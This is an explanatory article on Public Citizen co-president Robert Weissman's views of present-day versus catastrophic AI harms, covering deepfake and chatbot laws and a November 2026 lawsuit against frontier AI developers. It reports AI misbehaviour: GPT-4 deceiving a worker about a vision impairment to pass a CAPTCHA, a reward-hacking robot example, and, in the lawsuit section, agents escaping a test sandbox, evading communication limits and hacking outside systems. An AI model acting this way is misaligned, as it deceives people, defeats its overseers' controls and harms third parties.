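# Robert Weissman on present-day AI harms and catastrophic AI risk

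## Who is Robert Weissman, and what is the dispute over present and catastrophic AI harms?

Robert Weissman is an American public-interest lawyer and, with Lisa Gilbert, co-president of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group based in Washington, D.C. Since 2023 he and his colleagues have campaigned against harms that artificial intelligence (AI) already causes, such as deepfake fraud, biased decisions about jobs and housing, and chatbots that manipulate their users. They have also warned of disasters that more powerful AI might cause. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI arm of SpaceX, to halt work on more advanced systems, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

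Some researchers argue that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from the people AI is hurting now. Others respond that it would be reckless to ignore a possible catastrophe until it happens. The dispute peaked in the spring of 2023, just as Weissman and Public Citizen were starting to campaign on AI.

### Weissman and his organisation

Weissman has led Public Citizen since 2009, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Robert Weissman* (2018), a witness biography. For the two decades before that, he edited the *Multinational Monitor*, a magazine that tracked multinational corporations, and from 1995 he also ran Essential Action, a corporate accountability group. He has a law degree from Harvard and worked on getting HIV drugs to poorer countries. His staff page, Public Citizen's *Robert Weissman*, lists money in politics, corporate crime, trade, financial reform, drug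 prices, and access to the courts as subjects he will discuss with reporters, but it does not list AI. He came to AI as a critic of corporations, with no background in computer science.

The consumer activist Ralph Nader founded Public Citizen in 1971. The group reports 1 million members and supporters on its *About Us* page, but it reported more than 500,000 in a May 2025 statement to a House subcommittee (Public Citizen, 2025). Both figures include "supporters", so they probably measure the reach of a mailing list better than a dues-paying membership. The group's 2024 revenue was about $19.9 million, according to the Wikipedia article *Public Citizen*. It takes no money from corporations or governments.

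Public Citizen combines legal work, lobbying and public campaigning. A foundation does the research and public education, and a separate corporation, Public Citizen Inc., does the lobbying. Annenberg Classroom's *Public Citizen* lists six divisions, including Auto Safety, the Health Research Group and Congress Watch. The group formally petitions federal agencies to use their powers and runs mass petitions that supporters sign online. It also sues. Its Litigation Group dates from 1972, and the director, Allison Zieve, has argued five cases before the U.S. Supreme Court, according to Stanford Law School's *Allison M. Zieve*.

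### Proof of safety before sale

Public Citizen applies to AI a principle from its older work that a company should have to show a product is safe before selling it. Five of Weissman's colleagues, including Beller and Branch, made this argument in *Trump Administration's Reckless AI Agenda*, an attack on the administration's AI policy. They wrote that AI products "must prove they are safe, truthful, and accountable before reaching the public" and compared this to the rules for cars, food and medicine.

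The principle moves the burden of proof to the company, which has to show that a product is safe before it can sell it. Without the principle, people who are hurt after a product is released have to show in court that the product was to blame.

Car regulation is the founding example, though it predates Public Citizen. Americans Who Tell the Truth's *Ralph Nader* traces federal performance standards for motor vehicles to Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an indictment of the American car industry that set off a series of congressional investigations. Public Citizen's staff cite cars and medicine together as if they were regulated the same way, but they want the stricter system, drug approval, for AI. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and regulators check afterwards, while a drug company must win approval before it can sell a new medicine.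 Public Citizen thinks even the drug system is too loose, and complains that regulators often approve new drugs and devices without proof that they are safe and effective. Applying that system to AI will not be simple. A drug trial tests a medicine against a particular disease, but people use a general-purpose chatbot for almost anything, so it is much less clear what a company would have to prove.

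J.B. Branch, one of those colleagues, applied the principle to a consumer product in November 2025. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had rushed out Sora, its video generator, to get downloads when it should have been stress-testing it, and that much of the harm was foreseeable. A year later, the plaintiffs in a November 2026 lawsuit applied the same principle to catastrophic risk. Their complaint, quoted by Swenson (2026) in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* for the Associated Press, argues that no other industry "is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable, and that this applies even more strongly to products that could kill everyone.

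### What counts as catastrophic

*Present-day harms* are harms that AI systems already cause. Public Citizen's 2025 statement to Congress lists many, including wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error, a driverless car dragging a pedestrian along the road, and children killing themselves after encouragement from chatbots.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of mass casualties or very large economic damage from AI, for example through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a system that escapes its developer's control. California has given both terms a legal definition in SB 53, a law on frontier AI that the state enacted on 29 September 2025. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A frontier model, for the purposes of the law, is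 a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A catastrophic risk has to meet several conditions at once:

- The risk is foreseeable and material, and a frontier model would contribute materially to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
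- The harm comes from a single incident.
- In that incident the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

Legislators also wrote in exceptions, for instance for information that anyone could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

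The threshold is lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests, since fifty-one serious injuries would be enough, even with no deaths. But the single-incident condition excludes many harms. In the same month as Branch's remarks on Sora, Fortune reported seven new lawsuits over ChatGPT, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. A chatbot could contribute to a hundred such deaths separately and probably never meet the definition, because no one incident would be large enough. The law firm Goodwin wrote in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the law is aimed at catastrophe and leaves aside more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

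*Existential risk* is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. SB 53 has no separate term for it. Many arguments about AI go wrong because they don't distinguish existential risk from other catastrophic risks, even though a person can think a billion-dollar cyberattack quite likely and human extinction absurd.

### The extinction statement and DAIR's reply

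The 2023 dispute began in March, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

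On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta had signed. The organisers kept the statement to one sentence so that experts with differing views could say publicly that they took the worst risks seriously.

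Their best reason is that societies usually learn to manage a danger by living through it a few times, and nobody can do that with extinction. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, pointed out that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19 and argued for setting up institutions early this time. The philosophical essay *Big bang, low bar* states the underlying principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put a 5 per cent chance on human-level AI leading to outcomes such as extinction.

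The statement did not explain how AI might do this. Scott Niekum, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who signed it, offered an example in NPR's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*. If an engineer wants a robot to jump and rewards it for every inch it gets off the ground, the robot might climb a ladder instead, earning the reward without doing what the engineer wanted. Niekum worries that the same mistake could occur in a self-driving car or a weapon. The example makes the problem easy to understand, but it doesn't explain how such a mistake could lead to extinction.

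The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded, replied the same day. Dylan Baker, a research engineer there, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, and said that such talk distracts the public and regulators from the concrete harms of biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data, and energy use that worsens climate change. DAIR also recirculated the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, its answer to the March letter.

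DAIR's best reason, given in that earlier text, concerns responsibility. The harms of AI, the four researchers wrote, "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". When a police force arrests the wrong man because of a bad face match, there is a vendor to investigate and a police chief to question. With a hypothetical future mind, a regulator has nobody to hold to account, and a company that directs attention to it may escape scrutiny for what it sells today. There was some reason to suspect Altman's motives. *Experts Urge Action to Mitigate 'Risk of Extinction from AI'* (Stancil, 2023) reports that he had declined to sign the March letter, which specifically demanded a halt. He did sign the May statement, which committed his company to nothing. But a self-interested warning can still be true, and the suspicion doesn't carry over easily to Hinton, who had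 just resigned from Google to speak freely.

### Does talk of extinction distract?

In their public statements, the two camps were closer than the exchange suggests. In NPR's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023), Hendrycks said that managing several risks at once is a matter of "yes/and" and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms. Niekum brought up false arrests of Black people without a critic prompting him. The camps still disagreed about whether attention is so scarce that a headline about extinction takes it away from people whom an algorithm has wronged.

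Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, some read about its immediate harms, some about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. The existential threat stories raised belief that AI could cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants thought more likely throughout. In the second experiment, people who read the existential threat stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points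 lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant result. This effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

So the simplest version of the distraction claim, that frightened readers stop caring about bias, looks wrong. But DAIR's complaint was also about regulators, whose agendas aren't set by the people surveyed. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same reservation and treats the effect on funding, expertise and official attention as an open question. By contrast, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction claim largely unsupported, because attention to current harms has held steady or grown as talk of extinction spread. State legislation in the US is consistent with that finding. By Public Citizen's count, two-thirds of the states had banned deepfake pornography by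 May 2025, and half had laws against election deepfakes. But none of this can show whether the states would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Neither Weissman nor Public Citizen appears to have answered the May statement directly, but they had already taken a public position. On 18 April, Claypool and Hunt (2023) called for a pause in the spread of generative AI until the government had safeguards in place. Their Public Citizen report, *Sorry in Advance!*, was one on which Weissman gave feedback. According to Common Dreams' *Experts Demand 'Pause' on Spread of Artificial Intelligence Until Regulations Imposed*, they distinguished the fear that AI "could kill us all" from the harms they meant to document. In early May, the week Hinton resigned, Weissman wrote to Public Citizen supporters with a petition telling Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Amazon and OpenAI to stop at once.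 Later that month, executives from three of those companies signed the 22-word extinction statement, which did not require them to stop anything.

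## How does Weissman weigh present harms against catastrophic ones?

Weissman gave his fullest account of AI risk in *The Risks of AI and What We Can Do*, an article for his organization's members in the September/October 2023 issue of *Public Citizen News*. He began with "science fiction-sounding" scenarios in which an AI system becomes self-aware and puts its own needs ahead of people's. He wrote that these "can't be dismissed out of hand", but that the technology also poses "much more immediate, and much more certain threats".

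Weissman distinguishes AI that acts for itself from everything that people and companies might do with AI, from faking a photograph to building a nuclear weapon. The risks he described in the second group include new bioweapons, people working out how to build nuclear weapons, the loss of millions of American jobs (tens of millions by some estimates), and so much machine-made junk that the internet stops being useful for sharing knowledge. His position resembles that of DAIR, which holds that talk of extinction distracts from harms happening now, but some of the risks he described are catastrophic too. A new bioweapon could be a catastrophe by any definition, including California's. His distinction suits an organisation that works through lawsuits and petitions, because there is always somebody to hold responsible for harm that people and companies do with AI.

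"Certain" is too strong for much of the list, though. Weissman writes only that AI "can" make bioweapons easier to design and "may potentially" displace workers. In 2023, it was safe to predict that people would misuse a powerful tool, but much less safe to predict that they would build a bioweapon with it.

Self-awareness is also an odd place to draw the line. A system could escape its developer's control by pursuing a badly specified goal without being self-aware. Weissman knew this, having told supporters in May that catastrophe would not necessarily require "sentience". By the autumn, the only runaway AI he mentioned was the self-aware kind, which is the easiest to set aside.

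### The fake video before election day

Weissman's most developed example is a deepfake released just before an election. A campaign puts out a video in which its opponent seems to take a bribe or fall down drunk. The video spreads on social media, and voters cannot tell it is fake. The opponent has no time to deny it, and may have no convincing way to prove it false anyway.

He added that once people know deepfakes exist, they may doubt genuine recordings. His example was the *Access Hollywood* tape, which surfaced a month before the 2016 election and on which Donald Trump boasted about groping women. Weissman thought it nearly certain that Trump would have denied the tape was real if deepfakes had been common then.

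The election-eve fake has a lot in common with the catastrophes Weissman ranked below it. It may well not happen in any given election, but if it did, it would matter enormously and be very hard to undo. Hendrycks argued for preparing early against extinction on much the same grounds.

Weissman's last worry was a "potentially cumulative harm" in which people who cannot tell whether they are dealing with a human, or whether to believe what they see, lose the trust that a society needs to function. No single fake would cause that loss, so even a severe loss of trust could not meet the single-incident condition in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

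As a remedy, he proposed labelling all AI-generated content. The evidence for labels is mixed, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), an article by an AI policy scholar at the University of Denver. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, warning labels on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the posts. Labels that only identified the content as AI-generated had little effect on people's willingness to share it. In other research, people rated headlines as less accurate when they carried an AI label. A labelling rule could therefore increase the general doubt that Weissman wanted it to reduce.

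The 2026 midterms were a partial test of his forecast. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 AI-generated political ads, backed by $137 million in spending, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). In the project's September count, about 7 in 10 ads carried no AI disclosure. That count included harmless uses of AI and did not measure how many voters the ads misled. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) reports that election officials had begun to worry more about fake evidence of fraud than about fake candidates. In California's June primary, someone had used AI to alter real footage of ballot counting. Weissman was right that AI fakery would become routine in politics, but that is a weaker claim than the one about a blockbuster video that voters see too late to check.

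### What he tells Congress and what he tells supporters

Weissman's emphasis shifts with his audience. In May 2024, on the day four senators published a bipartisan roadmap for AI policy, he responded in Public Citizen's *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act*. He called political deepfakes "just the tip of the iceberg", then listed racially biased algorithms in health care, housing and criminal justice; intimate deepfakes of girls; fraud against older people; loss of privacy; the taking of creators' work; electricity demand; and corporate concentration. His last item was autonomous weapons, the only one with an obvious path to mass casualties. He left out bioweapons and loss of control. The Senate Rules Committee was about to vote on an election deepfake bill that day, so he may simply have been pressing for what Congress could pass.

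His emails to supporters read quite differently. The first is Public Citizen's petition email from the week of Hinton's resignation, which Fortune (2023) covered on 4 May 2023. In it, Weissman listed three dangers from most to least certain, the same order as in the autumn article: fakes and misinformation, which existing systems could already produce; job losses in the near future; and a "not zero chance" that AI could someday turn hostile to humanity. But the attached petition drew mostly on the least certain danger. It told the companies that they were in an arms race "without knowing if you can actually control" their systems, and that they must stop until everyone could work out how to proceed safely, "if that's even possible".

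That same week he also responded to a White House plan for responsible AI. In a statement reported by Common Dreams, he asked for a moratorium on the *deployment* of new generative AI until strong rules were in place. A company could obey that and still train bigger models in private. The email made a broader demand, that companies stop and figure out whether they could go forward at all. The two texts came only days apart, so a change of mind is unlikely to explain the difference. A petition email has to make people click, which is a reason to give its wording less weight than the article's.

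On 20 November 2026, Sommer (2026), a Bluesky user, posted what reads as a later email from Weissman and Gilbert to supporters about the lawsuit against five AI companies. They wrote that the suit was filed "last Thursday", which dates the email to the week after 12 November. "Even leaving aside" the executives' most grandiose claims, they wrote, advanced systems had already bypassed safeguards and broken into outside computers. They said AI agents had hacked private companies and submitted a false police report, all without human control. In 2023 Weissman had treated AI acting against human wishes as a remote possibility. His preference for the certain over the speculative hadn't changed much, but he and Gilbert could now point to incidents of a kind he had once called speculative.

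### The campaigns behind the ranking

Most of Public Citizen's AI work has addressed harms that Weissman treats as more certain. That work builds on Claypool and Hunt's *Sorry in Advance!* (April 2023), which sorted the harms of generative AI into five areas: democracy, consumers, inequality, workers and the environment. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had already found that Google's chatbot Bard produced false and potentially harmful narratives in 78 of 100 test cases. Claypool and Hunt set "more speculative threats" aside, but they did describe a case from OpenAI's research in which GPT-4 told a human worker that it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a CAPTCHA for it.

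They argued that regulation could also prevent the "nightmare scenarios" by slowing deployment until companies had shown that a technology was safe. If one rule reduces both kinds of harm, a campaigner has less need to rank them. But many rules don't reduce both, such as a ban on election deepfakes, which wouldn't address bioweapons.

**Election deepfakes.** The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, split 3–3 on Public Citizen's first petition and therefore did not consider it. In a Public Citizen statement, Weissman called this "a shocking failure even for a notoriously feckless agency." The group filed again on 13 July 2023, asking the FEC to clarify that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The petition drew more than 2,000 comments. On 19 September 2024 the commissioners voted against writing a new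 rule, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). They instead adopted an interpretive rule stating that the ban applies whatever technology the fraudster uses.

Weissman got less from the interpretive rule than it might seem. The rule does not bind campaigns, and it leaves open whether a deepfake of a candidate's words or actions counts as fraudulent misrepresentation, as The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) points out. The ban is also narrow. Its first part bars candidates and their agents from posing as another candidate or party in a damaging way, and its second bars anyone from posing as a campaign's representative to raise money. An anonymous prankster who fakes a video of a candidate drunk seems to fall outside both.

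The states did more. Maryland became the 30th with an election deepfake law in May 2026, according to Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, and Louisiana followed in June. The rows of Public Citizen's *Tracker* then show 31 states with laws standing, and the figure was still 31 on election day. Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, counts 33 states that have enacted such laws, but the laws in Hawaii and Massachusetts are no longer in effect.

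Most of these laws would not stop Weissman's election-eve video. According to the Kansas Press Association article, 28 of the 31 states only require a disclosure, so a fabricated confession can stay on air if it carries a warning. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some deepfakes even if they are labeled. Louisiana's law doesn't cover candidates for federal office. Powers Gardner and Cleland object to the whole approach. They argue that a liar can switch to another tool if legislators define AI narrowly, and that a broad definition may cover ordinary photo editing. They would punish narrow forms of election deception instead.

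Public Citizen has less work to show on **discrimination**. Weissman put biased algorithms near the top of his 2024 list, and his colleague J.B. Branch told a House committee in December 2025 that AI's harms, including automated discrimination, "are no longer speculative". But *From Principles to Policy* (Branch, 2025) lists the group's research on generative AI in general, deepfakes, the military and data centres, and no report devoted to discrimination. The group has acted on particular products, however. In October 2025 it urged the White House budget office, for the second time, to suspend federal use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, over accuracy and bias, according to the group's list of its filings.

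Chatbots are the best case for Weissman's approach, because the warning came first. In *Chatbots Are Not People*, a September 2023 report that Weissman helped edit, Claypool (2023) warned about companies that design chatbots to seem human. He singled out features such as the pronoun "I", expressions of emotion, and avatars with faces, and argued that businesses could use them to exploit people's trust. About a year later, the *New York Times* reported the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot. In Public Citizen's *Addictive and Abusive Human-Like Chatbots Pose Deadly Threat to Users*, Claypool linked the death to his earlier warning.

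Public Citizen published a second report, *Counterfeit Companionship*, and on 9 October 2025 it published the *Model State Law*, a draft for states to copy. The draft aims to protect under-18s and defines three restricted features. *Feeling simulation* means that a chatbot represents itself as human or as having emotions or desires. *Relationship simulation* means that it poses as a friend, romantic partner or therapist, or otherwise simulates a personal bond. *Companionship nudging* means that it prompts the user to come back for emotional support. Because these definitions cover design choices, a legislator doesn't have to prove that a particular conversation caused a particular death. When Public Citizen launched a tracker for such laws, 3 states had enacted protections and 27 had bills pending, by its count.

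Weissman and his colleague Savannah Wooten wrote one of the group's reports, *A.I. Joe: The Dangers of Artificial Intelligence and the Military*, dated 29 February 2024. Military AI doesn't fit neatly into either present or catastrophic harm. In the 2023 article, Weissman had already announced campaigns against new Pentagon budget lines for AI weapons and against the idea of weapons that decide to kill without human intervention.

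### Does "more certain" mean "more important"?

A common way to compare a certain harm with an uncertain one is to multiply the size of each by its probability, which gives the *expected harm*. Suppose one harm is certain to affect 100,000 people, while a disaster that would affect 100 million has a 1 per cent chance of happening. The expected harm is 100,000 people for the first and 1 million for the disaster, ten times as many. If the disaster's probability is 0.1 per cent, the two are equal, and at 0.01 per cent the disaster's expected harm falls to 10,000 people, a tenth of the certain harm.

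The order of priority depends on how unlikely the disaster is, so "more certain" is not enough to settle it. Weissman has not put a number on that likelihood. His "not zero chance" could mean 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, which give opposite answers in this example.

His position is at least easier to defend than that of people who want to drop the subject. *Nature*'s editors urged readers in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to them. When Weissman says the risk "can't be dismissed out of hand", he accepts the essay's main point, that a small chance of something terrible deserves attention.

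The sum also counts a person who loses savings to a deepfake scam the same as a person who dies, which favours the present harm. But it is a one-off comparison, so it misses that present harms recur every year. A campaigner also needs to know how much harm a given effort would prevent, which is different from how much harm there is. In the example, a law that halves the certain harm spares 50,000 people. A measure that cuts the chance of disaster from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent spares 100,000 in expectation, and looks twice as good. But officials can count fraud victims before and after a law, whereas nobody could confirm that the chance of disaster had dropped by a tenth of a point. For a group that has to show results to members and legislators, this is a better reason to work mainly on present harms than the certainty of those harms, though Weissman did not offer it in the article.

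### Whether catastrophe stories crowd out other worries

Three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that Weissman's emails warning of catastrophe do not undermine his own campaigns by making people care less about bias and fraud. Stories about existential threats did not consistently lower participants' concern about immediate harms. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT write the news items from real headlines, in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

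In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. They realised that this question might mix up probability and severity. In the second, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be, and in the third they asked all three questions.

Some results contradicted the distraction claim. In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk raised belief that AI could cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the second, they lowered the perceived impact of those harms but somewhat raised their perceived likelihood. Neither shift reappeared in the third.

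The participants also judged immediate harms more likely than existential ones, much as Weissman does, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. That is strange if one of the outcomes is the end of humanity. The ten-point scale may partly explain this, since it can't show that one harm is thousands of times larger than another.

In comments published by the University of Zurich, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Weissman already writes about both catastrophic and present harms, discussing bioweapons and faked videos in the same article. But the experiments presented stories about each kind of harm separately, so they cannot show how readers respond to a message that combines them.

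## What has Public Citizen asked lawmakers and courts to do about frontier AI?

Public Citizen wrote a model law on chatbots and has campaigned state by state for election deepfake laws. It has done much less on bills about frontier models. Its clearest positions on frontier AI come from a fight over whether states may regulate AI at all, and from the lawsuit it joined in November 2026.

### The frontier bills

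California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used for anything risky. The bill's supporters have cited a post in which Weissman regretted the veto. The post suggests he was sympathetic to the bill, but it is unclear whether Public Citizen endorsed it while legislators were still voting.

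A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires less of developers and whose definition of catastrophic risk leaves out many chatbot harms. Large developers must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws let a company release a model without first proving it safe, so neither meets the standard Public Citizen says it wants.

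A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, came closer. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on the day Newsom signed SB 53. Developers would have to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark for the tests. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further, with a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

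It is unclear whether Weissman or Public Citizen formally backed SB 53, the RAISE Act or either federal bill. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill fits Public Citizen's principles best, but that is weak evidence of support, because advocacy groups often agree with a bill and spend their lobbying time on something else.

### Pre-emption

Public Citizen's view of *pre-emption*, a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject, is much clearer. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. Public Citizen opposed this moratorium, which threatened state laws on deepfakes and chatbots as well as frontier models, and included no federal rules to replace them. The Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

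The next attempt to limit what states could do came in 2026, in a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that promised federal oversight in return. Weissman's colleague J.B. Branch objected that the draft would block state laws on model development and leave discrimination, fraud, AI companions and deepfakes unaddressed.

These are two separate complaints. If the draft blocks only laws on model development, states could still legislate against deepfakes and companion chatbots, and Congress's silence would not directly harm those laws. The states would mainly lose laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which deal with catastrophic risk. So Branch was defending state power over harms that Weissman had ranked as less certain in 2023, and also complaining that Public Citizen's main causes would gain nothing from the deal.

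Timing is also a problem, because states would give up their powers on the day such a law took effect, while federal oversight would start only once an agency had the staff, money and will to do it. Public Citizen spent more than a year pressing the Federal Election Commission about deepfakes and got an interpretive rule that binds no campaign, while 31 states ended up with laws in force. That experience gives it good reason to want federal oversight working before the states step back.

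Congress could answer much of the objection by setting a federal minimum and letting states go beyond it, as it does with the minimum wage. But the companies want one national rule and would have much less reason to support a deal without one.

### The lawsuit of 12 November 2026

By November 2026 Congress still hadn't regulated frontier AI, although the Democrats who had just won control of it were talking about doing so. Public Citizen and three other nonprofits instead sued five AI developers in San Francisco Superior Court. Its co-plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, which is named first in the suit, the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represents the plaintiffs. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits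 on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) counts seven legal entities as defendants, because OpenAI and SpaceX's AI arm each appear twice.

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge forbid business practices that are unlawful or unfair. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's use of their property, such as computer systems, as Swenson reported. They also call the companies' conduct a *public nuisance*, an old legal category for harm to the public at large. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post on the filing, they accuse the companies of five unlawful practices:

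- pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The list doesn't include deepfakes, biased decisions or manipulative chatbots, the subjects of most of Public Citizen's AI work. But the last two practices on it involve things AI systems have reportedly already done, so the suit isn't only about what Weissman used to call speculative threats.

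### The incidents

The plaintiffs open Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* with those events. They write that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform. OpenAI did not find out until days later. The platform was Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Hetzscholdt's newsletter analysis, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), says the agents were taking part in an internal cybersecurity test. They found ways to communicate with one another despite restrictions meant to stop them, then exploited security flaws to reach the internet. OpenAI acknowledged the breach, and Hugging Face published its own findings.

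The plaintiffs also list an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. They cite reports that several companies were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which models acted without human intervention.

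The listed incidents are good evidence that developers cannot always control their systems. They are weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, since none seems to come near SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The plaintiffs respond that today's frontier systems are "the least capable they will ever be". That is probably true of the technology, but it doesn't show whether safeguards will improve as fast as the models.

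The evidence is also stronger against some defendants than others. According to the news reports the plaintiffs cite, every incident named in their opening paragraph involved OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Meta and SpaceX will probably point that out.

### The executives' warnings

The plaintiffs' second body of evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. They quote Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Elon Musk of SpaceX comparing AI development to "summoning the demon", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on the need to keep superintelligence under human control. They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who puts the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent.

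Quoting a company's own leaders against it is sensible, since a developer can hardly dismiss its chief executive as an alarmist. But some of the quotations are weaker evidence than others. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and Musk made his in 2014, long before he ran an AI company, so neither was speaking for a defendant. Amodei's 25 per cent refers to a future that goes very badly, which needn't mean extinction. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs overstate this when they write that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to devastation "including the deaths of literally every human being on the planet".

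The most useful document may be the amended registration statement that Anthropic filed on 10 November, two days before the suit. A registration statement is the disclosure a company makes before selling shares to the public. According to the plaintiffs, Anthropic warned in it that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. A company can face legal liability for misleading investors in such a filing, so the warning is harder to dismiss than one given in an interview. But lawyers fill the risk sections of these filings with every conceivable problem, partly to protect the company from later lawsuits.

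### The freeze, and Weissman's statement on it

The plaintiffs want a judge to bar the five developers from building or releasing any system more capable than the best they had on 12 November 2026, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI. Hetzscholdt and EconoTimes both describe these two bans. The first ban goes further than the deployment moratorium Weissman proposed in 2023 because it also covers development.

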